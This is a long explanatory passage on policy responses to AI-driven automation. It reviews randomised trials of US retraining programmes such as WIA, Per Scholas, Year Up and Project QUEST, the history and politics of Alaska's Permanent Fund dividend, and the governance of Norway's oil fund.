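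The camp and 1930s Marienthal are also among the few places where researchers have studied people for whom unemployment was normal, and it still harmed them. But both places were very poor, and their residents had grown up expecting to work. A generation that had always received a comfortable income without working might feel differently. A trial could begin to test this by giving two groups the same paid task and telling only one that software could do it.

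## Randomised trials of retraining

The state pays for a guaranteed job for as long as someone holds it, but it pays for a training course once, and if the course works, the trainee moves into a job that an employer pays for. Retraining therefore depends on employers still needing people. In the economic models, skills earn almost nothing under full automation, so retraining is a policy for the years before full automation, or for a future in which AI remains a tool.

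American researchers have run randomised trials of retraining since the 1980s. Broad public programmes raised earnings modestly or not at all, while a few smaller programmes that each prepare people for one industry raised them by thousands of dollars a year.

### The broad federal programmes

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded classes, on-the-job training and job-search help for poor adults and young people who had left school. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) drew on a randomised experiment with 21,000 people at 16 local programmes. Applicants assigned to the control group could not use JTPA services for a time, but they could still enrol at a community college or in another programme.

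Women who took part earned $1,837 (15%) more over 30 months than they otherwise would have, and men earned $1,599 (8%) more, according to Education Week (1994). In today's prices, those gains are very roughly $1,800 a year for women and $1,600 a year for men. Young people who had left school gained little.

In 1998 Congress replaced the JTPA with the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), which the Department of Labor later tested in a trial known as the "gold standard" evaluation. Mathematica, the research company that led the trial, reports that more than 34,000 job seekers at more than 200 job centres were randomly assigned to three groups from November 2011 to April 2013. The researchers chose the trial's 28 local areas at random, so the results apply to the programme's users nationwide.

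The first group could use only core services, such as online information about careers and vacancies. The second could also use intensive services, which *The WIA Adult and Dislocated Work Programs* describes as mainly job counselling and one-on-one help from staff. The third could use all services, including training for those who qualified.

The personal help raised earnings over 30 months, but access to training added no detectable gain. At 15 months, Abt Associates' *How to Help More Americans Get Jobs and Earn More* suggested that trainees might not yet have had time to leave training and find better work, but no gain had appeared by 30 months either. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) cautions that a stronger economy or more generous funding might have changed the results. The programmes cost about $1.8 billion for about 7 million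 job seekers, or roughly $260 each, so few people can have received a long course.

### When the comparison group trains too

The WIA lottery controlled access only to training that WIA paid for. People in the other two groups could pay for a course themselves or find a grant elsewhere, so the trial compared more training with less.

Suppose a course raises yearly earnings by $3,000. If 40% of the people with access take it and 30% of the comparison group take a similar course elsewhere, the share trained differs by only 10 percentage points, so average earnings differ by only $300. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation in earnings of $15,000, chance alone can produce a gap of about $1,300 in either direction, so the evaluators would report no detectable effect even though the course worked. Dividing the $300 by 10% would recover the $3,000, but it would also multiply the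 chance error by ten.

Something similar may have happened in three recent trials of health care courses that lasted six to eight months. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reports no detectable rise in earnings over three years. People who won a place by lottery trained little more than those who lost, and the jobs at the end were relatively badly paid.

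The small difference is still useful to a government considering a training entitlement, because the entitlement would also pay for some courses that people would have taken anyway. The state would gain only the difference from its spending.

### Courses for one industry

Katz and colleagues reviewed four trials of sector programmes, which train people for jobs in one industry that is hiring locally. The trials covered eight programmes and 6,465 people. One trial, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at four organisations, including Per Scholas, which teaches IT in New York. Year Up gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes followed by a six-month internship, mainly in IT or finance. Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through community college courses in health care, such as nursing.

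The costs in the table are in prices from 2022 or later where the sources give a price year. The WorkAdvance figures are in 2025 prices.

| Programme | Length of course | Cost per person | Early gain in earnings | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas (WorkAdvance) | 15 weeks | $8,000 | 31% in years 2 and 3 | 5% in year 10, possibly chance |
| The other three WorkAdvance providers | 2 to 32 weeks | About $7,200 to $9,300 | From −1% to 12% in years 2 and 3 | No clear gain in average earnings in year 7 |
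| Year Up | One year | $28,290 | About 40% in years 2 and 3 | 30% in year 7 |
| Project QUEST | 23 months on average | $14,400 | 21% in year 6, after lower earnings during the course | 15–20% in years 9 to 14 |

Arnold Ventures, a foundation that paid for the long follow-up of Per Scholas, reports the ten-year results in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). People with access to the course earned about $42,000 more over the ten years than the comparison group. The yearly gap was more than $5,000 in years 7 and 8, but it shrank to about $2,500 in year 9 and $2,000 in year 10, too small to rule out chance.

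Between years 8 and 10, the trainees' earnings grew by 9%, while the comparison group's grew by 20%. The last two years of the study fell between 2020 and 2023, when employers short of staff were raising low wages quickly, so the comparison group may have caught up for reasons unrelated to the value of the training. The dates also make AI an unlikely cause of the catch-up.

Year Up's earnings gains have lasted better. Arnold Ventures' *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2026), which describes Year Up despite its title, reports a gain of $8,251 in the seventh year and no sign of fading. Employers paid $16,700 of the cost in return for interns. The net gain to society over seven years was $34,328 per participant, according to Abt Associates' *Benefits That Last*. Trials of three other programmes for young people, including the federal Job Corps, found earnings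 gains below 10% after three to four years.

Project QUEST has the longest record. Arnold Ventures' *Project QUEST* (2024) puts the earnings gain at about $6,000 a year in years 9 to 14, but the trial had only 410 people, and the gain was no longer statistically significant in the last two of those years. San Antonio Report, a local news site, puts the total gain at $54,000 over 14 years.

### Why some courses raised earnings

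The successful courses mainly moved people into better-paid jobs. *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022) reports that by the seventh year none of the four WorkAdvance providers had a detectable effect on employment, but three had increased the share of people earning at least $40,000 a year.

All four providers screened applicants, prepared them for work, trained them for an industry certificate, introduced them to employers and stayed in touch after they started a job. Only Per Scholas clearly raised average earnings in the seventh year, so these services alone do not guarantee lasting earnings gains.

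The choice of industry explains part of the difference. Per Scholas graduates who entered IT most often became computer support specialists or network administrators, jobs that paid an average of about $49,000 and $63,000 a year in the census data that Katz and colleagues used. St. Nicks Alliance in Brooklyn trained people for pest control and the removal of hazardous materials, which paid an average of about $27,000 and $33,000. Its trainees found work in those fields more often than the comparison group did, but at first they earned no more. Per Scholas's experience may also have helped, since it had been running most parts of the model since 1998.

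Training probably mattered more than help with finding a job. Two of the providers began by placing about half of their participants in work before training them. They found that this went badly and largely stopped doing it in autumn 2012. People who enrolled later gained more, but the difference could be due to chance, and whether participants trained first was not randomised.

Certificates may explain why the gains lasted, because a recognised certificate lets a worker prove her skills to the next employer. About 54% of the Per Scholas group earned a certificate in the field, compared with 8% of the comparison group, a far larger gap than in the health care trials. Employers provide less networking training than would benefit the industry because they risk losing the trained workers to rivals, and low-paid workers can rarely afford the courses themselves.

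Support during the course lets people without savings finish it. Year Up typically pays $150 a week during classes and $220 during the internship, and Project QUEST requires weekly counselling and helps with tuition. Nobody has run these courses with and without the support to measure its effect.

### Screening and a right open to everyone

Per Scholas turns away people who seem unlikely to finish the course and people who could easily find a job without it. Year Up looks for motivated applicants with "manageable life challenges". Some WorkAdvance providers required a drug test, and all had minimum standards in reading and maths.

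Screening alone cannot have produced the measured gains, because the lottery included only people who had already passed it. Screening also doesn't guarantee that a course will succeed, as the weaker results at three of the WorkAdvance providers show. But it does limit who the results apply to. A 15-week IT course may do little for someone who struggles to read the manual or has nobody to look after her children.

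Screening may also help graduates find jobs. An employer that has hired good staff from Per Scholas may trust the next graduate partly because Per Scholas selected her. People in the comparison group had passed the same tests but had no provider to vouch for them. If some of the gain comes from this trust, the gain would shrink once anyone could enrol. None of the four trials admitted people who had failed the screening, so researchers don't know how much of the gain would remain in an open programme. National training accounts differ even more from the programmes in the trials, because they usually drop both the screening and the close ties to employers.

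San Antonio has tried to expand the QUEST model through Ready to Work, a programme funded by a voter-approved sales tax. It aimed to place 80% of graduates in full-time jobs paying at least $15 an hour within six months. By October 2024 it had placed 59% within six months and 77% within a year, according to San Antonio Report. QUEST, one of the four contractors, placed 60% within six months. These rates don't measure the programme's effect on earnings, but they show that QUEST, despite three decades of experience, missed the target when it took on more people and more industries.

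Expansion could also make trainees compete with each other and with other job seekers. If there are 100 vacancies for network technicians, training 1,000 people mostly changes who gets them. Katz and colleagues cite a French trial of job search help in which a substantial part of participants' gains came from displacing other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. Sector programmes reduce this risk by choosing industries that are short of staff. If AI reduced the number of vacancies across the economy, there would be fewer such industries.

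### Entry-level jobs and AI

People enrolled in these trials years before ChatGPT's release. The IT job that Per Scholas graduates most often took, computer support specialist, is now exposed to AI because support specialists spend much of the day answering routine questions, which chatbots do well.

Per Scholas acknowledges in its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) that "entry-level pathways are shifting". It now also trains people for data centres, building automation and semiconductor manufacturing, which it describes as more resilient to automation. It had changed its training before, from computer repair and refurbishment in the early 2000s to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, with large earnings gains both times. St. Nicks Alliance had more trouble when, during its trial, environmental clean-up companies switched from hiring people directly to using staffing agencies, and it had to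 add courses in other fields.

Per Scholas reports that 81% of its data centre graduates found a job within a year, and that those whose first job was in a data centre earned $53,000 on average, three times their previous income. These figures do not measure the effect of the course. In the earlier trial, 81% of the Per Scholas group and 75% of the comparison group had a job in the third year. Most people in that trial were unemployed when they applied, so almost any job would have multiplied their income. A new trial under way at sites outside New York could show whether the training still raises earnings.

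None of the trials described here enrolled people who had lost work to AI, or taught people to use AI in their jobs. Per Scholas offers its graduates further courses in AI, cybersecurity and cloud computing, and reports that wages were 14.7% higher seven to twelve months afterwards. That rise could be normal for people early in a technical career. Researchers have also followed displaced and AI-exposed workers without randomly assigning them to training, which gives weaker evidence.

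Project QUEST may have helped older workers more than younger ones. Participants who enrolled between the ages of 35 and 64 earned nearly $139,000 more than their comparison group over 14 years, compared with an average gain of $54,000 for all ages. But this was a small subgroup of an already small trial, and participants as a whole had earned only about $13,300 in the year before they joined, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Project QUEST* (2022). As with a guaranteed job, someone who lost a $70,000 job to AI would probably still face a large pay cut after retraining, because even the Per Scholas group averaged only about $44,800 in the tenth year.

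### What a fading gain is worth

Suppose a course costs the state $8,000 and raises a worker's earnings by $4,000 in the first year. If the gain shrinks by $800 a year, it totals $12,000 over five years. If the worker pays 20% of the extra earnings in tax, she keeps $9,600 and the state gets back $2,400, which reduces its net cost to $5,600. She gains $1.71 for each net dollar the state spends, compared with $1 from an untaxed cash payment.

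| What happens to the $4,000 gain | Total rise in earnings | Worker keeps | Net cost to the state | Worker's gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades over five years | $12,000 | $9,600 | $5,600 | $1.71 |
| Fades over five years, and she gives up $4,500 of pay to attend | $7,500 | $6,000 | $6,500 | $0.92 |
| Fades over two years | $6,000 | $4,800 | $6,800 | $0.71 |
| Stays the same for ten years | $40,000 | $32,000 | $0 | The course pays for itself |

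Ignoring interest, the course gives the worker more than cash would if it raises her total earnings by more than it costs, whatever the tax rate. The Per Scholas result, $42,000 over ten years, is close to the bottom row and already accounts for the pay people gave up during the course. A course as expensive as Project QUEST's would not earn back its cost if the gain faded over five years.

Across all four WorkAdvance providers, the average earnings gain in the second and third years was $1,965, about half the figure in the example. That gain would have to last about four years without fading to match cash. It did, since average earnings were still 12% higher around the sixth year. If AI changes the skills that employers want every two or three years, the gains from future courses may not last that long.

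Cash is also more certain for the individual, because everyone who is given $8,000 receives the full amount. More than a fifth of the people who won a place at Per Scholas had not completed the training 18 months later, and some who complete a course never find a better job.

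## Alaska's oil fund and its yearly dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid an equal yearly dividend to nearly every resident, adult or child, from a fund it built with oil money. Advocates of ownership hope a public fund would be safer from yearly budget politics than a cash benefit, and Alaska's experience is a test of that hope. Several American plans for public stakes in AI companies cite the fund as a model.

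### What the constitution protects

Large-scale oil production began on Alaska's North Slope in the 1970s, and state legislators quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million. The spending alarmed residents, who also worried about what would happen when the oil ran down (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund.

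The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its royalties and similar income from oil and minerals into the fund. The state may only invest this principal, and spending it would take another constitutional amendment. The investment income is much less protected. Under the amendment's text, as quoted in the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), it goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", so an ordinary majority of legislators can decide what happens to it.

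The fund keeps this income in a separate account, the earnings reserve. On 30 June 2026 the whole fund was worth $91.9 billion after returning 12.42% over the year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The principal made up $73.8 billion of this and the earnings reserve $18.1 billion.

Oil started the fund, but most of its growth came from leaving money invested. The state has paid in about $59.4 billion, of which only $20.8 billion came from mineral royalties, according to the corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026). The rest of that total is $27.6 billion that legislators moved from earnings into the principal to offset inflation and $11 billion they added in special deposits. The remaining principal is the rise in value of investments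 the fund has not yet sold.

### One year's dividend, worked from the formula

The legislature's first dividend law, in 1980, would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck it down because it treated citizens unequally, and in 1982 the state paid everyone the same $1,000 instead.

A formula in state law then set the amount. It takes 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five fiscal years and divides half of the result equally among eligible residents. Net income includes interest, dividends from stocks and the profit on assets the fund has sold, but not gains on assets it still holds. Since 21% of five years' income is roughly one average year's income, the formula gives residents about half of what the fund earns in a typical year. Using five years of income keeps one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

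The table shows how the 2016 dividend was calculated. The first two amounts are calculated backwards from the sum the legislature approved, and the last one from the number of people the state paid.

| Step | 2016 |
|---|---|
| Net income over five years | About $13 billion |
| 21% of that income | $2.72 billion |
| Half of the 21%, for dividends | $1.36 billion |
| Dividend per person | About $2,000 |

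Alaskans received $1,022.

### How the dividend lost its protection

Oil prices had collapsed and the state's budget was short of money. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the $1.36 billion for dividends. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have taken three-quarters of its members. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the legislature to reserve the fund's income for dividends permanently, with no yearly vote and no possibility of a veto.

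The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids setting aside state revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The court ruled that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for income coming out. The dividend therefore needs the legislature's approval every year, like spending on roads, and the governor can veto it.

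Legislators had approved the transfer every year since 1982, apparently to avoid this legal problem. The formula lasted for over three decades because politicians chose to follow it, and they stopped the first time doing so became expensive.

In 2018 the legislature passed a new payout rule for the whole fund. Each year the state may take 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years to spend on both dividends and public services. For the fiscal year that began in July 2026, the average was about $80 billion and the payout was $4 billion. That payout is about 4.3% of the fund's latest value, because the average lags behind when the fund is growing.

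The new rule left the old dividend formula in place (Bailey 2018, *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*). Alaska therefore has one law that limits the total and another that promises residents a large part of it, and neither binds the legislature. In practice, the legislature has followed the 5% limit more closely than the formula, which politicians now mostly quote when they campaign for a bigger dividend.

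| Year | Paid per person | Amount under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The same |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About $2,000 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | More than $2,300 |
| 2024 | $1,702, including $298 for energy costs | About $3,500, by one senator's figure |
| 2026 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | About $3,650 |

In 2025 more than 600,000 people received $1,000 each, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The 1982 dividend was also $1,000, which is worth more than $3,000 in today's money. The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), and the 2024 figures come from Juneau Empire's *This year's Permanent Fund Dividend is $1,702*. The latest payment is from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026),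 and the $3,650 is from the governor's budget papers, published by the Alaska Legislature.

Alaska's fund has grown from nearly $60 billion in mid-2017 to $91.9 billion, as advocates of ownership would expect, but the dividend rose only from $1,100 to $1,200. Most of the growth went to the state budget.

### Dividends or schools

The fund now supplies more than 60% of the state revenue that legislators can spend as they choose, more than oil and gas do, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. A dividend of $3,650 would cost $2.3 billion, or 58% of the fund's payout this year, and leave $1.7 billion of it for everything else. In an earlier budget debate, the legislature's analysts estimated that the state could balance its budget with a dividend of $1,535, but the formula's $3,688 would leave a deficit of more than $1.2 billion (Juneau Empire's *Balanced state budget next year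 can include a $1,535 PFD*).

In the 2026 negotiations, the governor proposed the full formula amount. In April a House committee approved $3,800, which depended on taking $1.4 billion, about half the balance, from the state's main rainy-day fund. Spending from that fund requires a three-quarters vote in both chambers, and without it the dividend would have dropped to about $1,500 (KYUK, *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings*, 2026). A week later the full House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). The final law paid $1,000, plus the $200 for energy.

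Dividends compete directly with other spending in that budget. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division estimates that a $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, so each extra $100 costs about $67 million. The House version also gave public schools a one-time increase of nearly $158 million, about the cost of adding $234 to every dividend.

Residents still benefit from the money the state keeps. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980, and without the fund it would need new taxes or much smaller services. But a lower dividend takes the same amount from everybody. In 2026, a family of four received $9,800 less than the formula would have given it. That is about a quarter of a $40,000 income and 2.5% of a $400,000 income. An income tax that raised the same sum would have taken far more from the richer family.

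All seven members of the Senate Finance Committee once tried to settle the matter by proposing to reserve three-quarters of the yearly payout for services and a quarter for dividends, then worth about $1,420 a person, according to the Juneau Empire. A quarter of this year's payout would be $1 billion, about 50% more than the cost of the $1,000 dividend. A fixed split would let the dividend grow with the fund, but a later legislature could ignore the split too.

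The same politics affect the yearly transfer from the fund's earnings to its principal, which protects the principal from inflation. The law sets the amount, but legislators have to approve it. In eight of the twelve fiscal years from 2016 to 2027, they transferred less than that amount or nothing at all, including 2026, when they fell $1.56 billion short. An extra $4 billion in 2020 made up for part of this, leaving a shortfall of $4.6 billion. The missing money is still invested in the earnings reserve, but a simple majority of legislators can spend it there, which they can't do with the principal.

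Keeping too little in the reserve would also be a problem, because the yearly payout can come only from there. After $4 billion was set aside for the current year, the reserve held $10.6 billion in cash profits. If the fund made no further profits, that would cover fewer than three more payouts, after which the state would receive nothing from a fund that still held more than $70 billion.

### Whether Alaskans work less

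Jones and Marinescu built a synthetic control for Alaska, a weighted average of Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They chose the weights so that its employment rate and its mix of ages, education and industries resembled Alaska's from 1977 to 1981.

Between 1982 and 2014, Alaska's employment rate was on average 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the weighted average of other states used for comparison. Jones and Marinescu repeated the calculation 1,836 times for other states and starting years, and 94% of those runs produced a larger gap. The share of people aged 16 and over working part-time rose by 1.8 points from a base of about 10%, and only 2% of the repeat runs had a gap that large. The increase was concentrated among married women.

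These results are reassuring for cash, but the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for employment runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Studies of Swedish lottery winners, who work slightly less after a win, imply that Alaska's dividend should have cut employment by about 1.7 points, which is well within that range. The part-time finding also depends on the method. When Jones and Marinescu used the same weights for both outcomes, employment rose by 3.2 points and the rise in part-time work could have been due to chance. When they compared Alaska with Washington alone, the part-time effect nearly disappeared. The Alaska evidence rules out a mass withdrawal from work, but not much more.

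By contrast, Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn (2018) found that Alaskans work fewer hours when dividends are larger. They compared families of different sizes, which receive different totals, and years with high and low dividends. Jones and Marinescu point out that this method doesn't capture the effect of a whole state receiving money and spending it locally. A barber who gets a dividend may want to work less, but his customers also get dividends and want more haircuts. Feinberg and Kuehn measured only how people respond to their own dividends, so both studies may be right.

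Jones and Marinescu estimate that this extra spending should have raised employment by about 1 point, offsetting more than half of the expected 1.7-point fall. When they checked this by industry, they found that employment fell by 4.8 points in industries that sell outside the state and did not change in those that serve local customers, as their explanation predicts. But this is weak support, because the stand-in for these industries resembled Alaska very poorly even before 1982.

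The American cash trial had too few recipients for their spending to create jobs, so a payment to everyone might reduce employment less than the trial suggests. But a payment funded from taxes would lose part of this advantage.

### Poverty and inequality

The effect on poverty is clearer. *Resource rents, universal basic income, and poverty among Alaska's Indigenous peoples* (Berman, 2018) examines Alaska Natives in remote areas, where barely half of working-age adults had a job in 2015. Official surveys miss much of the dividend because they do not count the income of children under 15, and many adults forget to report a payment that arrived months earlier. Berman therefore removed any reported dividend from each family's income and added the correct amount for every eligible member.

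| Rural Alaska Natives, 2011–2015 | Poor without the dividend | Poor with the dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| Children | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| People aged 65 and over | 13.3% | 7.6% |
| Everyone, below half the poverty line | 13.4% | 8.1% |

The calculation assumes that people would have earned the same without a dividend. If some would have worked more, the true reduction in poverty is smaller.

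In 2000 the dividend did far more, lowering the poverty rate in the same population from 26.7% to 14.3%. It has since shrunk relative to other incomes, and more families are now so far below the poverty line that the dividend doesn't lift them above it. Part of the change is statistical, because the official definition of a family leaves out unmarried partners, who have become more common, and this makes some households look poorer than they are.

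Across the state, the dividend has cut the number of poor people by 20% to 40% since 1990, according to *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman 2024). Without it, up to 15% of Alaska's children would be poor instead of 10%. But it lowered the Gini coefficient for income by only 0.02, since a small payment can lift many people over the poverty line while barely narrowing the gap between them and the rich. The reduction is about the expected size, because an equal payment lowers the coefficient roughly in proportion to its share of all income. A payment worth 5% of income would lower a coefficient of 0.42 to 0.40.

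Some research even finds that the dividend increases inequality in both the short and the long run, according to Alaska Business' *What we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, which summarizes a University of Alaska review. The findings probably conflict because the methods differ. Berman adds the dividend to incomes and holds everything else fixed, so an equal payment necessarily makes incomes more equal. Studies that track inequality over time also reflect what people do with the money. Richer families may invest it while poorer ones spend it, and some people on low pay may work less. These studies can also reflect things the dividend doesn't cause, such as a rising stock market, which raises both dividends and the incomes of the rich. Berman's figure is the better guide to what the payment itself does.

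### Spending, health and crime

Households seem to spend a good part of the dividend soon after it arrives. Lorenz Kueng (2018) estimated that they spend about 25 cents of each dollar on goods that don't last, such as food, and Jones and Marinescu double this to allow for purchases such as cars. Poor households spend some of it on overdue necessities. In *Permanent fund dividend increases residential payments for water services*, Johnson, Molina and colleagues (2024) found that the dividend raised what households paid for water and sewer services in 18 Alaskan villages between 2012 and 2016.

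The review that Alaska Business summarises reports a modest increase in birth weight, mainly among babies of mothers on low incomes, and strong evidence of less obesity among three-year-olds. These findings are more encouraging than those of the American cash trial, in which adults' physical health did not improve. A little extra money may improve health most during pregnancy and early childhood.

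Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer (2020) studied police records in Anchorage and found 14% more incidents involving drugs or alcohol on the day after the dividend arrived, and 10% more over the following four weeks. Property crime fell by 8%, violent crime did not change, and the effect over a whole year was small. Monthly payments might avoid the rise in drug and alcohol incidents, but a lump sum of several thousand dollars lets a family buy a boat engine or clear a debt, much as lump sums in Kenya paid for shops.

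Almost all of this evidence comes from the years when the state still followed the formula. Jones and Marinescu's data end in 2014, and the data in Berman's 2018 study end in 2015, when a family of four received $8,288. In 2026 a family that size received $4,800, and prices were much higher, so the dividend now probably reduces poverty by less than these studies found.

### From a supplement to a living

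Most Alaskans who received the dividend had jobs or lived with someone who did. From its start to 2014, the dividend averaged about $3,900 a year per household, or 7% of what people earned from work. Nobody in Alaska has had to live on the dividend, so it can't be used to learn how people behave or feel when a public fund is their main income. The closest cases are the remote villages that Berman studied, where 22% of people were still poor after the payment.

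The fund is also very large for Alaska's population, holding about $124,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Senator Sanders's proposed AI fund would hold about $20,600 for each American. If Alaska sent residents the full $4 billion payout instead of spending part of it on services, each would receive about $5,400 a year, less than half of what the American cash trial paid.

Alaska's fund was politically easier to build than the AI plans would be, because the state already owned the oil and legislators began saving before anyone depended on the money. Jones and Marinescu caution that a basic income paid from taxes could have worse effects on work than Alaska's dividend, because the taxes may discourage work. Alaska also turned a single risky source of income into a mix of shares, bonds, property and private companies. An AI fund could diversify in the same way by gradually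 selling its AI shares, but it would then provide less insurance against automation.

The timing of the 2016 cut is the more worrying precedent. Alaska reduced its dividend when its other main source of revenue collapsed, just when residents who had lost oil jobs would have needed it most. Widespread automation would put a national government in a similar position. Wage tax revenue would fall, schools and hospitals would still need funding, and a fund full of profitable shares would be the easiest place to find the money. A clause in the state constitution has kept Alaska's politicians from spending the fund's principal for fifty years, but the dividend has never had that protection.

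## Norway's fund, which pays no dividend to individuals

Norway owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, which Norwegians call the Oil Fund. It pays no dividend to residents and instead helps pay for pensions, hospitals and schools. Because Norway never promised a dividend, its politicians don't have to weigh one against public services every year, as Alaska's do. They argue mainly about how much of the fund to spend and which companies it should invest in.

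### From the oil field to the state budget

Oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits from Norwegian fields, through the ordinary company tax and a special petroleum tax. They can deduct what they invest, so the tax falls mainly on profits beyond those needed to make the investment worthwhile. The state also owns stakes in many of the fields, paying its share of the costs and collecting its share of the income. It owns two-thirds of Equinor, the largest Norwegian oil company.

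By law, all the state's net income from oil and gas goes into the fund. Parliament then takes out enough to cover the gap between the state's other income and its spending. If the state earns 700 billion kroner from oil and gas and the rest of the budget falls 600 billion short, the fund gains 100 billion. In 2016, 2017 and 2020 the state took out more than it put in.

The fund invests only abroad. If Norway had spent or invested all the oil money at home, prices and wages would have risen and its other exporters would have struggled to compete, a problem economists call Dutch disease.

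Under a rule dating from 2001, the state may spend only the fund's expected real return (the return after inflation) over time. The government estimated this return at 4% a year, then lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. A fund that pays out no more than its real return keeps its purchasing power indefinitely. The rule is a political commitment, not a clause in the constitution, and it lets the government spend more in a recession and less in a boom.

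The fund returned an average of 6.6% a year from 1998 to 2025, or 4.3% after inflation and management costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Key figures*. That return could cover a 3% annual payout, but the 5% that Alaska and Senator Sanders's bill allow would have slowly reduced the fund's real value. At Norway's 3%, Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay about $618 a person each year instead of $1,029.

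### What the fund is worth and what it pays for

The fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by the Norwegian state broadcaster NRK. That is about $2.35 trillion, or $420,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million inhabitants, more than three times as much per person as Alaska's fund. In 2024 the fund was worth about 490% of mainland GDP, which excludes offshore oil and gas, according to the IMF's *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework* (2025).

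Recent returns have varied widely. The fund gained 15.1% in 2025, according to the pensions magazine IPE, and lost 1.9% in the first quarter of 2026, which Lapshin attributes partly to American technology shares. It was up 9.4% by mid-year. It lost 0.5% in the third quarter because rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds while its shares gained slightly, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026).

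The fund now grows much more from investment returns than from new oil money. In the first half of 2026 its investments earned 1,753 billion kroner, while net deposits added 89 billion, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*.

The Norwegian government planned to spend 579.4 billion kroner from the fund in 2026, or 26.8% of the state budget, according to its *3.1 Fiscal policy in 2026*. For 2027 it proposes 608.4 billion, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). That is nearly 70 billion less than a strict 3% would allow.

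If Norway divided the 2027 sum equally, each resident would get about 109,000 kroner, or $11,600, almost as much as the American cash trial paid each recipient per year. The state would lose the funding for more than a quarter of its budget and have to raise taxes or cut services.

The yearly spending is 12.6% of mainland GDP, adjusted for the business cycle, according to the Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget*. That is more than the transfer of 11% of GDP that Nayebi studied, but it requires a fund nearly five times the size of the mainland economy.

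### Who decides what

Norway divides control of the fund among four bodies.

| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Parliament | The law on the fund, the yearly spending and major changes of strategy |
| Ministry of Finance | The investment mandate, including the share index the fund must follow and the limits on each type of investment |
| Norges Bank, the central bank | Which investments to buy and sell within the mandate, how to vote the shares and which companies to exclude |
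| Council on Ethics | Which companies to investigate for serious harm, and what to recommend to Norges Bank |

The mandate can be specific. For example, it caps investment in renewable energy infrastructure at 2% of the fund, and in May 2026 such investments made up only 0.4%, according to Norges Bank (2026).

This arrangement does much to prevent ministers from meddling in companies. The fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH). It holds about 1.5% of the average listed company and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any of them. In November 2025 it voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but Tesla's other shareholders approved it by a wide margin.

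The fund also has little reason to seek lenient regulation for its companies, because foreign governments regulate most of them. An American fund that held American AI companies would have more reason to, because its own government would regulate them. A 50% stake would also give it far more power over those companies than Norway's fund has over the ones it holds. Norway's stake in the oil company Equinor is a closer comparison, because the state owns most of the company, taxes it and decides where it may drill.

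### The dispute over ethics

In 2025 the fund was criticized for owning shares in Israeli companies involved in the destruction of Gaza, and it later sold them, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). The fund also excluded the American machinery maker Caterpillar, which drew a protest from the US State Department. The government feared that the same ethical rules might next force the fund to sell Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which provide computing services to the Israeli state.

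In November 2025 parliament suspended the council's recommendations. The government appointed a committee to review the rules, and the fund has since operated under interim guidelines. Later that month the governing Labour Party signed a budget deal with two smaller parties. In one clause, the parties asked the government to press Norges Bank to ensure that the fund's investments complied with the Genocide Convention, according to The Jerusalem Post. So parties bargained over the fund's investments as part of the state budget despite the separation of roles.

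The committee reported on 15 October 2026. It proposed that the council keep judging whether a company poses an ethical risk but stop recommending what to do about it. Under the proposal, Norges Bank would usually try to influence the company before selling its shares. The fund would also be allowed to buy shares in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

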